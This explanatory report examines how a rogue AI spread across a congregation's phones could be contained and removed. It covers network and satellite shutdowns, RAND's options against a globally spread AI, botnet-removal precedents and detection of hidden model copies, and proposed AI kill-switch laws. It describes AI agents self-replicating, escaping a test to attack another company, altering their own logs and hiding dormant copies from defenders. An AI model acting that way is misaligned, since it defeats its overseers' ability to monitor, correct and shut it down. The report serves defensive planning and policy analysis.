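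Satellite internet is increasingly a way around a shutdown, because a customer's dish can connect without using any national provider. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 cuts to satellite services in seven countries in 2025, up from four cuts in 2024, and describe soldiers seizing terminals and jamming their signals. Authorities can therefore cut satellite access too, but they have to seize terminals one at a time, and jamming covers only a limited area.

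Cutting the power is a less thorough way to cut off a network. When Cuba's whole electricity grid failed on 16 March 2026, the country's internet traffic fell by about 65 per cent. In another collapse five days later, it fell by as much as 77 per cent. The remaining traffic presumably ran on batteries and generators. Cutting a country's electricity to stop an AI would black out homes and hospitals and leave more of the internet running than Uganda's order did.

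### Shutting down the whole internet

Michael Vermeer, who called a kill switch for a single building potentially trivial, also wrote *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a RAND paper that assumes an AI is spreading around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering what would follow.

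The first option is to shut down the internet, for example by attacking its routing. A small group of networks, known as Tier 1, form the backbone and exchange traffic with each other for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, as Egypt's providers did, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. But many Tier 1 networks are outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. Other networks' systems would also detect the change and probably filter it out or reverse it automatically.

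Vermeer also considers BGPSec, a security extension that requires networks to sign their route announcements. Its certificates depend on five regional registries, so whoever controlled those could make other networks reject the signed routes. This matters only where providers use the extension, and few do. In a small survey in 2022, only 15 per cent of participants had reviewed or tested it.

He thinks an attack on the domain name system (DNS) might be easier. DNS translates names, such as a church's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. The system has 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations run on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If every root server stopped, many lookups would still work for a while because other servers keep copies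 of recent answers, but most would fail after about a day.

Germany had a small-scale DNS failure on 5 May 2026, when the registry for .de addresses began issuing invalid digital signatures. Servers that check signatures rejected every request for a .de site. Ohlsen explains that pages failed to load and email bounced, although the websites' own machines were working normally. A program that already knew a site's numerical address could still have connected.

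The main flaw in attacking DNS is that an AI could connect to other machines without looking up their names. Vermeer worries that a clever AI would do this, but even a simple program can. The Slammer worm picked numerical addresses at random and never looked up a name. An attack on DNS would therefore be much more effective at keeping people off the internet than at stopping a worm.

The third way is to disable the internet exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables that carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Vermeer counts over 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables, and considers it impossible to disconnect them all in a useful time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables might still disrupt most traffic. A power failure at one interconnection facility in Honduras supports the idea that such chokepoints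 exist. It affected at least 11 major providers and reduced the country's web traffic by 63 per cent for about three hours, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3*. But the other 37 per cent got through, and large companies also have private links that bypass the exchanges.

Vermeer suspects that a capable AI could set up its own new routes after a routing attack. That would be much harder than using numerical addresses, because the AI would need to control routers at both ends of a working line. The worms in the laboratory experiments took over servers and workstations, but rebuilding a backbone would require much more. His objection applies more strongly to the superhuman system he has in mind than to anything demonstrated so far.

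At best, all three methods only contain the AI. People would still have to organise its removal without the internet.

### A nuclear pulse from space

The second option is to destroy the electronics an AI runs on. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first part, E1, lasts a fraction of a second and induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which may be enough to destroy the small components attached to it. A slower part, E3, can damage power lines and transformers.

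Much of an AI's hardware might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up roughly 50 volts, and large data centres are often built in ways that give this protection. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how much equipment would fail unless someone set off a real pulse.

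Long cables collect more of an electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so the electricity grid would be more exposed than a phone in someone's pocket. A pulse might put out the lights in the hall but leave some of the phones running on their batteries, still playing the AI's speech.

The pulse from a single explosion can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75 per cent of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 (15 million ÷ 100,000), with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

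An electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it did more damage to the AI than to the people fighting it. An AI with shielded machines or stored backups could recover while its opponents had no electricity, computers or telephones. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks a global pulse is extremely unlikely to meet the conditions for success, and that if people know which data centres the AI is using, cutting their power would probably be better.

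He left out missile strikes on data centres and power stations because they seemed too hard to carry out worldwide. Within one region, though, strikes can evidently keep known machines out of use for a long time, along with everything else that ran on them. In March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Ohlsen reports that on 30 April, about two months later, Amazon still couldn't reliably serve customers from the Emirates region.

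### AI sent against AI

Vermeer's third option is "tool AI", meaning narrow programs with little or no ability to pursue their own goals. He describes two kinds, and neither exists yet.

Vermeer credits his colleague Edward Geist with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processors with pointless calculations, leaving the rogue AI with less computing power. Vermeer would ideally build in a kill switch, but he warns that the AI might find it and use it against the vermin.

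This approach targets a real weakness. For instance, vermin that kept the few GPU machines busy could have stalled the copies of Guan and colleagues' worm on all the other machines. But vermin would also slow down every machine they entered, including a hospital's.

A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need enough skill to break into machines and defeat an adversary that adapts, while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, since an AI with strict limits might lose to one without any. But the hunter could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. If computing power largely decides the contest, the hunter could win despite its restrictions.

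The options can also interfere with each other. A tool AI sent to hunt the rogue AI has to travel over the same network, so shutting down the internet would keep it from reaching its target. Vermeer suggests sending in tool AI first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, with a nuclear pulse as the last resort. He doubts that even this combination would be enough.

He concludes that today's technical tools probably wouldn't be an effective remedy against an AI that had spread worldwide, though tool AI looks somewhat more promising than the other two options. He recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis, which would make coordinated local and national responses possible. He also considers it imperative to prevent such a crisis, because there may be no effective remedy.

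Vermeer's conclusions are reasonable for the case he studied, but they aren't evidence against smaller cuts. He deliberately excluded dividing networks and switching off particular data centres, and he expects such measures to be critical parts of an overall strategy. An AI that did nothing worse than preach to 300 people would not come close to justifying any of his three options.

### What a cut takes from the defenders

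The people trying to stop an AI use the same networks as everyone else. How much they lose from a cut depends mostly on how many people it covers and how long it lasts.

Cutting off a whole country would block far more emergency calls than cutting off the hall. Suppose each person makes 0.7 emergency calls a year, roughly the rate in the United States. Cutting off the 300 people in the hall for an hour would have about a 1 in 40 chance of blocking an emergency call (300 × 0.7 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.024), and less in practice because someone could walk outside to call. Cutting off a country of 60 million for an hour would block about 4,800 calls, and going outside would not help. An internet cut that spared ordinary phone calls would block far fewer, but many modern phone lines also run over the internet.

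The difference in cost is just as large. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 directly cost at least $90 million, or about 22 cents per person per day. At that rate, cutting off 300 people for an hour would cost about three dollars. The estimate is old and excludes losses in tourism and online trade, so a modern figure would be much higher. Even at 100 times the 2011 rate, disconnecting the hall for an hour would cost about $300, while disconnecting a country of 60 million would cost about $55 million.

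Modern economies also depend on networks in ways that an average cost doesn't capture. On 13 November 2026, an accidental failure in one communications network stopped flights from departing across the United States for more than four hours, while the rest of the internet was working. IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) reports about 12,462 cancellations that day, though the aviation regulator didn't attribute all of them to the halt. IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #2* (2026) reports that in-flight Wi-Fi activity on US airlines fell to 15 per cent of the previous day's level as planes landed and others stayed on the ground.

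Hospitals would have particular trouble with a long cut. Many keep records on remote servers and receive test results over the network, so staff would have to work on paper. They could mostly manage for an hour, but over weeks the delays would affect treatment. Shops could take cash until it ran out. Some card terminals can store payments to process later, though the shop bears the risk that a payment fails.

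A long cut also prevents machines from receiving security updates. IPinfo reports that in November 2026 Google's researchers described an AI system that turns published security patches into working attacks without human help. If a country reconnects after a month offline, its machines lack a month of patches, and anyone outside has had that month to work out attacks from them. Reconnecting everything at once could give the AI an easier target than it had before the cut, so administrators would do better to open connections to the update servers first.

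A network cut may harm defenders most by stopping them from talking to each other. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI got in touch, and a national cut might have prevented that contact. A sudden cut can also frighten people. In January 2025, Myanmar's military cut the internet and phone lines in Tamu township while it was bombing nearby towns. An aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio said people watched their phone signal and ran for shelter when it dropped, because an airstrike tended to follow. During a national cut, officials would need to explain over the radio why people's phones had stopped working.

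Losing a network is much easier to manage when there is a second one. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency temporarily disconnected its classified internal network to install a software update and patch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by IBTimes UK. Officials said that separate secure systems could still carry urgent intelligence to the president. The congregation could prepare a backup on a smaller scale. Before anyone unplugs the router, someone could write down the phone numbers of the app's company and the mobile operator, and find a landline or a phone the AI hasn't taken over.

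## Whether the remaining copies could be found and removed

The congregation will eventually want its phones back. If a copy of the AI has survived, turning the phones and the network back on gives it back all the access it lost, and it can start spreading again. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment without removing the threat "resets the clock" to the conditions before the cut.

A surviving copy could restart by simple means, since many programs start automatically when a machine does. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to come back in a similar way. His example, in which dormant copies on consumer devices reactivate once people relax, is conjecture. He acknowledges that the AI would first need login details for many devices, which would take long-term planning and considerable skill at hacking or persuasion.

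Ordinary malware has survived removal campaigns for years without any such planning, so the history of botnets is the best available evidence on whether people could clear an AI from hundreds of phones.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker was a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 new web addresses a day and tried to contact them. The worm's author could send new commands by registering any one of those addresses. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, worked out the formula and registered or blocked the addresses first. The group directed the machines' requests to sinkholes, which are servers that record which machines contact them but send no commands.

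Conficker's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 possible addresses a day from 1 April 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the coalition had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries. It blocked most of the addresses, but nearly a million machines had already received the new version. Members saw cutting off the author as their biggest success and not cleaning the infected machines as their biggest failure, though some doubted that cleaning them all had ever been realistic.

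The number of systems infected with Conficker passed seven million in late October 2009, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found from sinkhole records that nearly a million were still infected about five years later. Both figures are rough, because a sinkhole records the internet addresses that infected machines connect from, and one machine may use several.

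The botnet's creator had abandoned it by then, so the records mostly measure how fast owners clean their machines when nobody is trying to stop them. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent in a year. At that rate, 189 of the congregation's 300 phones would still be infected after a year, and it would take about 12 years to get down to the last one.

Several countries had set up national centres to speed this up. Germany's informed owners through their internet providers and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found that such centres had no visible effect on Conficker, although much of Germany's response took place before its centre opened. They suggest that some providers may not have thought a botnet without a controller was worth cleaning up. For the same reason, providers could neglect a silent AI. The machines infected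 with Conficker were still a risk, because the weaknesses that had let it in could let in other malware, and some machines also belonged to a newer botnet called GameoverZeus.

Mirai infections disappeared much faster, with 92 per cent gone after two weeks of quarantine. Quarantine gives the owner a reason to act, but Mirai was also easier to remove because it was stored in a device's working memory and a restart erased it. The congregation would have an advantage over most owners of machines infected with Conficker, because everyone in the hall would know something was wrong.

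### Emotet and PlugX

Police had more success with Emotet, malware that spread through spam email and installed other criminals' programs on the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide.

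The police could reach infected computers without finding each owner. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that they replaced the malware on the seized servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded during an update Emotet had already scheduled. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT (2021), reports that German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet itself on 25 April.

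Emotet was back less than seven months later. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, found new infected emails on 15 November. A second botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Emotet had often installed TrickBot in earlier years, and the police file did not remove other malware, so some of the programs the police left behind may have helped to bring Emotet back. Likewise, people could delete the program that preached through the phones but miss another that could reinstall it.

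The FBI's removal of PlugX, spying software used by hackers working for the Chinese government, was smaller and more precise. French police and the French company Sekoia.io had found a way to make PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it worked and did no harm. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks before the last one expired on 3 January 2025. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

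Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* gives a much larger figure of at least 45,000 US internet addresses that had exchanged data with the malware's control server since September 2023. One computer can appear under many addresses in a year, so the FBI did not necessarily miss nine computers out of ten. But the command could reach only computers that were online, so any that stayed switched off for those five months would still have had PlugX. Likewise, a phone left switched off in a drawer during a removal effort would keep its copy of the AI.

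### BadBox 2.0

BadBox 2.0 is closer to the congregation case because it ran on Android devices, mostly cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors that Google had never certified. Human Security, the company that exposed it in March 2025, counted more than a million infected devices. Google put the number at more than 10 million when it sued the unnamed operators in New York that July.

Researchers redirected some of the botnet's control addresses to sinkholes, and Google set Play Protect to block the apps involved. That protected certified phones but did little to clean the devices that were already infected. Many of these were sold with the malicious software built into the system software. A factory reset would not remove it, because a reset erases only what the owner has added. The FBI advised people to consider disconnecting suspicious devices. It is unclear how many devices are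 still infected.

### A botnet with no controller

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, is the best precedent for an AI whose copies sustain each other. Every infected device stores the malware and can pass it on. The devices also exchange lists of other infected devices, so the police have no central server to seize.

In late 2023, somebody, possibly Mozi's makers or the Chinese authorities, sent the infected devices an update that replaced Mozi with a program meant to shut it down. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025, although many observers had called the shutdown a complete takedown. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022. The studies counted hosts differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the kill switch evidently did not eliminate the botnet even though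 it reached the devices.

The Mozi botnet survives because it still spreads to devices with old, unpatched flaws. Nobody seems to be maintaining it, and it has no AI model to plan its attacks. An AI could last as long without outwitting anyone, provided it could still reach enough vulnerable devices.

| Botnet | Known size | Method | Time | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Over 7 million systems in late 2009 | Blocked control addresses, patches, notices to owners | About six years | Nearly a million machines |
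| Emotet | 1.6 million computers | Seized servers, then an uninstall command | Three months | Other malware; Emotet returned within seven months |
| PlugX in the US | At least 4,258 computers and networks | Court warrants and a delete command | About five months | Unknown |
| BadBox 2.0 | 1 million to more than 10 million devices | Sinkholes, app blocking, a lawsuit | Unfinished in July 2025 | Malware in the devices' system software |
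| Mozi | About 17,000 hosts a day in 2022 | A kill-switch update | About two years | About 12,500 hosts a day |

### What made removal possible

Police could remove Emotet and PlugX because each program ran whatever commands its server sent, no matter who controlled the server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes another operation that deleted a botnet's code from victims' computers, after it had infected more than 700,000 of them. Once police control the server, the number of infected machines hardly matters, because the same command works on all of them.

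Copies are also easier to find and remove when they are all alike. All copies of a given version of the Conficker worm behaved the same way, so a single tool could recognise and remove them. The Honeynet Project wrote one that stopped the worm running in a computer's memory, and a "vaccination tool" that kept three versions from coming back.

An AI with copies on many machines might have no single controller to seize and might be able to rewrite its own code, as was true of the worm built by Guan and colleagues. Defenders might try to send the copies an order to delete themselves, but a model that can interpret the order may not follow it. They could perhaps trick the copies with misleading text, as attackers do with AI assistants, but this has not been tested as a way to clear a whole outbreak.

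Air and colleagues also found that the agents in the Palisade experiment set up each copy with different folders, start-up scripts and settings, and used several methods to transfer the weights. A search for one script would have missed most of the other copies.

These problems apply less if the AI runs remotely and has only put a simple program on the phones. That program needs a controller to send it new speech. It may also be identical on every phone, in which case Apple or Google could remove it much as Google removed malicious apps in 2011.

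### The traces a copy leaves

Even without a fixed form, an AI running on a machine is hard to hide completely. The signs Air and colleagues list are large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new programs for running models, and scans of the network for other machines. A 119-gigabyte transfer followed by hours of heavy processor use should be easy to notice on an office computer that normally handles only email.

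The same signs are much weaker evidence on machines that already run AI models, because large transfers and busy processors are normal there. Detection is also slow compared with copying. Each copy in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite.

A copy would leave only small traces on a phone. A 1.5 GB model takes up just over 1 per cent of a phone with 128 GB of storage, and writing a sermon with it would barely drain the battery. Recent phones also contain models installed by Apple or Google, so finding a model on one would not prove that the AI had copied itself there.

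A dormant copy would leave even less to find, because it uses no processor time and sends nothing. But its files are still in storage, and something has to wake it. If a small program does this by regularly checking the news, it has to connect to the internet, and those connections may show up in the router's records. If a timer does it, there may be no activity to detect until the timer goes off.

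An infected phone's own records are also unreliable evidence of whether it is infected. Guan and colleagues did not rely on their worm's logs, because the worm could change the code that wrote them. They also checked each machine directly, from outside and inside, for running copies, raised privileges and files left over from an installation. An attacker with the same control over a machine could also delete logs or make the traffic look ordinary.

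### When the weights are public

If the model were secret, deleting every stolen copy would eradicate it, because only the developer would still have the weights. An open-weight model can't be eradicated this way. Even if the congregation cleared all 300 phones and the owners of every hijacked server did the same, the weights would still be on public websites and on the computers of people who use them legitimately.

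Eradication can then only mean removing what turned the public model into this particular preacher:

- **The harness.** Every copy of it has to go, including any on rented servers.
- **The instructions.** These may be in a prompt, a message that an AI assistant will read again later, or a memory file that survives a restart.
- **The access.** This includes stolen passwords, login keys, accounts and the flaws the AI used to get in. If the AI stole the prayer app's sending credentials, it could use them from a new machine after people had cleaned every old one.

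Cutting off access probably matters most, because a new harness takes little work to write and instructions take seconds to copy. Changing a password or repairing a flaw works against copies that nobody has found and any that somebody later starts from the public file.

Searching for the weights is still worthwhile. Unaltered downloads of a model are identical, so a scanner can compare a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with those of known models. A match would be very suspicious on an office print server but would mean little on a researcher's computer. The scan would also miss a file that had been changed even slightly, because its fingerprint would be different.

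Gruetzemacher thinks Vermeer's proposed hunter AI would be more useful for this kind of search than for containment, because the hunter can't quickly cut another AI off from the infrastructure it needs.

### Reconnecting the 300 phones

Nobody can prove that all 300 phones are clean. A sensible procedure would therefore limit the harm a missed copy could do and make it likely that someone would notice it.

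1. **Inspect.** Keep the phones offline and look for unfamiliar apps, large unexplained files and unusual battery use. Set two or three infected phones aside for investigators, because a reset may destroy the evidence of how the AI got in.
2. **Reset.** Erase every phone, including those that look clean.
3. **Update.** Install the latest system software before the phone connects to anything else.
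4. **Reconnect in groups.** Turn on 30 phones at a time, on a network that keeps them from contacting each other.
5. **Watch.** Check each group's traffic and battery use before the next group connects, and keep checking afterwards.

Gruetzemacher thinks data centres may need a specially designed "safe mode" for such checks. Many Android phones already have a safe mode, which starts the phone without the apps its owner has installed. If the AI speaks through a phone in normal mode but not in safe mode, one of those apps is probably responsible. If it still speaks in safe mode, the problem is probably deeper in the system.

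Inspecting the phones is useful for learning what happened, but it is a poor way to decide which ones to reset. Suppose 30 phones hold a copy and an inspector has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. On average, the inspector will miss three, and the chance of missing none is about 4 per cent (0.9^30). Resetting all 300 phones would remove most copies without anyone having to find them. Copies in the system software could survive, and a technician may have to remove them by reinstalling the whole system from a clean computer.

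Owners could undo the reset by restoring a full backup that contains the malicious app. It is safer to restore only photographs and contacts, then reinstall apps from the official store. People should use a device the AI never reached to change their passwords. Otherwise, the AI could log back in to their accounts as soon as the phones were online.

Experience with Conficker suggests that the phones have to be updated before normal use. The Honeynet Project reports that various organisations saw cleaned computers become infected again after a restart. But a phone usually needs a connection to download an update, so the hall's network should at first allow connections only to the update servers. If each update is 3 GB and the 300 phones share 200 megabits per second, the downloads will take ten hours. Some people could update their phones at home instead, if their home networks are clean.

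Reconnecting the phones in groups limits the damage from a missed copy, but a first group with no sign of the AI is only weak evidence that the other phones are clear. If 27 of the 300 phones still held a copy, a random group of 30 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. If only three did, that chance would be about 73 per cent. People therefore have to watch every group after it reconnects.

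It is hard to say how long they should watch. A day would probably be enough to catch a program that starts preaching or attacking other phones as soon as it has a connection, but it would miss one that waits for a month. Emotet took more than six months to return. Reviewing the router's records once a week for the rest of the year would take little effort, but those records would not cover phones that use only mobile data.

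Gruetzemacher notes that replacing the equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he doesn't expect anyone to replace a society's infrastructure unless the damage had been close to existential. One congregation could conceivably replace its phones, and 300 new ones at $300 each would cost $90,000. It would be a better use of money to replace only the phones that no longer get security updates, since the AI could most easily enter those again. The replacements should be certified models from a known seller, because many of the BadBox devices were infected when they were new.

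## Who may order the cut

People may switch off their own equipment without asking anyone. The owner of the hall's router may unplug it, listeners may turn off their phones, and a company that runs the model may stop its own service. Legal problems start when someone wants to switch off equipment that belongs to someone else, such as a mobile mast, the phone of a listener who refuses, or a hijacked server in another country.

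### What each person may switch off

In the United States, the position is roughly as follows.

| Who | What they may cut | What gives them the right | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the hall | Their own phones | Ownership | Take someone else's phone |
| Whoever runs the hall | The Wi-Fi, the sound system, the meeting itself | Control of the building | Block other people's signals |
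| App company or app store | An account, an app, its notifications | Terms of service | Enter phones beyond what those terms allow |
| Mobile carrier | A customer's number, its own cells | Contracts and its licence | Ignore its duties on emergency calls |
| Cloud host | A customer's server | Contract | Touch servers elsewhere |
| AI developer | Its own service | Contract and ownership | Enter machines that hold a copy |
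| Police | Equipment that a warrant covers | A court, or an emergency too urgent to wait for one | Act alone in another country |
| Federal government | Some communications in an emergency | Emergency powers | Override the Constitution |

An usher may restart one of the last 15 phones or carry it outside only if its owner agrees. If the owner refuses because they want to keep listening, whoever runs the hall may ask them to leave, but the usher shouldn't grab the phone.

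A hijacked server is harder to deal with. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids people to enter a computer without permission, even with good intentions. If an AI developer traces a copy of the preacher to a dentist's server, it may telephone the dentist, but it may not break in and delete the copy. Police with a warrant can do so, as the FBI did when it removed the PlugX malware from infected computers.

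### Cutting a phone signal

The owner of the hall can't lawfully use a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out phone signals. Federal law bans private jammers, and the FCC makes no exception for businesses, classrooms or homes. A jammer would also block calls for an ambulance, and it wouldn't stop a sermon already stored on the phones.

A church may turn off its own router, but it would risk a penalty if it used the router to break connections between other people's phones. In 2014, the hotel company Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after staff at a Nashville hotel used the hotel's Wi-Fi system to disconnect guests' own hotspots.

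Public bodies have more freedom to order a cut, but even a small one can be contentious. On 11 August 2011, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a San Francisco transit agency, turned off mobile service in its downtown underground stations for about three hours. It wanted to keep protesters from coordinating a demonstration over a fatal shooting by BART police. BART didn't need the carriers' help because it controlled the power to the underground antennas. Passengers who had nothing to do with the protest also lost service, and the cut set off more protests.

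Two years later, California changed its law so that officials generally need a court order before they interrupt communications to protect public safety. They may act first if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but they must then apply to a court within six hours. An unwanted sermon wouldn't qualify for this exception, though an attack on a hospital's systems from the phones might.

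The federal government also has a procedure for wireless shutdowns, Standard Operating Procedure 303. It followed the London bombings of July 2005, after which authorities in New York turned off mobile service in road tunnels with little coordination. Under SOP 303, state or federal homeland security officials take a request to a national coordinating centre for communications. The centre asks questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then passes the request to the carriers. A similar process restores service.

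The government has kept most of the procedure's text secret, and a federal appeals court accepted its reasons in 2015, so outsiders can't tell how serious a threat has to be. The procedure dates from a time when officials feared that a single phone call could set off a bomb and kill people, which is a much stronger reason to use it than an AI preaching to a congregation.

The president has a broader power under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the government to close radio stations in a war, disaster or other national emergency. The section's provision on wired communications applies only in a war or under the threat of one. Congress wrote these rules long before the internet, so it is uncertain how they would apply to a national cut.

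### Silencing people at worship

If officials cut off a hall's network access because of what an AI is preaching there, they are censoring the AI. American courts are very suspicious of orders that stop speech before anyone has heard it. An AI has no recognised right to free speech, but its listeners have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask for foreign political mail before the post office would deliver it. Members of the congregation who wanted to hear the AI could challenge the cut on similar grounds.

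Cutting a congregation's access during worship also raises a religious freedom objection. Under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, a federal authority that substantially burdens religious practice must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Courts can be strict about protecting religious practice even in an emergency. In November 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the Supreme Court relied on the Constitution's protection of religion to block New York's limits of 10 and 25 people at services in the worst-affected areas.

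In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that an overly broad block had violated a student's freedom of expression. Turkish authorities had blocked all of Google Sites to shut out one website, which also made his unrelated academic pages unreachable.

Supporters of a cut can reply that the AI had no permission to use the phones, so cutting it off would be justified whatever it was saying, religious or not. The congregation could also go on praying and singing without the phones.

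That reply is convincing when an owner turns off a phone or an app company throws an intruder out of an account, but much less so when a government closes the local cells, because a less restrictive measure is available in the room. The congregation might also decide that it likes the preacher, as the churches that applauded an AI version of Charlie Kirk's voice apparently did. People can consent to a voice on their own phones, but not on behalf of others whom those phones are being used to attack.

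### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already taken models offline without a law written for the purpose. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, writes that an export control directive from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two most powerful models. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Lieu considers the directive a blunt trade measure that officials had to improvise, with no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

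His alternative is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which he introduced in the US House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these measures. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

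The bill covers systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

An order requires a "covered incident". Unintended conduct would count if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding from a monitoring system would also count. The last trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

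The sermon could qualify under that last trigger because the bill's definition of lost control sets no minimum level of harm, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, describes the power as covering systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". If a commercial model started preaching through the phones on its own, the secretary could arguably act. If a criminal had told it to preach, lawyers could argue over whether the criminal was its operator. In either case the order would have to be proportionate, so suspending one account would be easier to defend than shutting down the model.

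The bill is less clear about whether it covers the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text before an attack happens.

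The deadlines are also long compared with the speed of these systems. A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August. After an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable".

Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the revenue test of $500 million a year, that is about 15 days of revenue from the technology. But a company with revenue above $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would probably matter more to the largest companies.

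On 26 November 2026, the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Kennedy's bill and the other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. Targeted News Service reports that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the bill on 16 September. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance it that same day, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

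The Senate could still take up Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill in the ordinary way, because an objection to unanimous consent blocks only the fast route. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* nevertheless describes the bill as officially killed.

Kennedy's bill would require a switch but leave its use to the company, so it would not have resolved the doubts of OpenAI's staff during the training run of 20 September. Lieu's bill partly avoids this weakness.

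Other proposals would give the decision to public officials. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* covers two more, the SAFE AI Act and a set of recommendations that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released on 18 November. The recommendations include the power to order an immediate shutdown.

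| Proposal | Who decides to stop the AI | What allows it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The AI company | The company's own judgement | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; sponsors preparing changes |
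| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline only |
| California's recommendations | State government | An emergency | Not law; the governor-elect plans to work on them from January |

Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" rely on judgement and don't specify what evidence would meet them. The criticism is fair for the outlines, though the final texts may be more precise. Lieu's bill is more precise about deaths and damage, for which it gives numbers, than about lost control.

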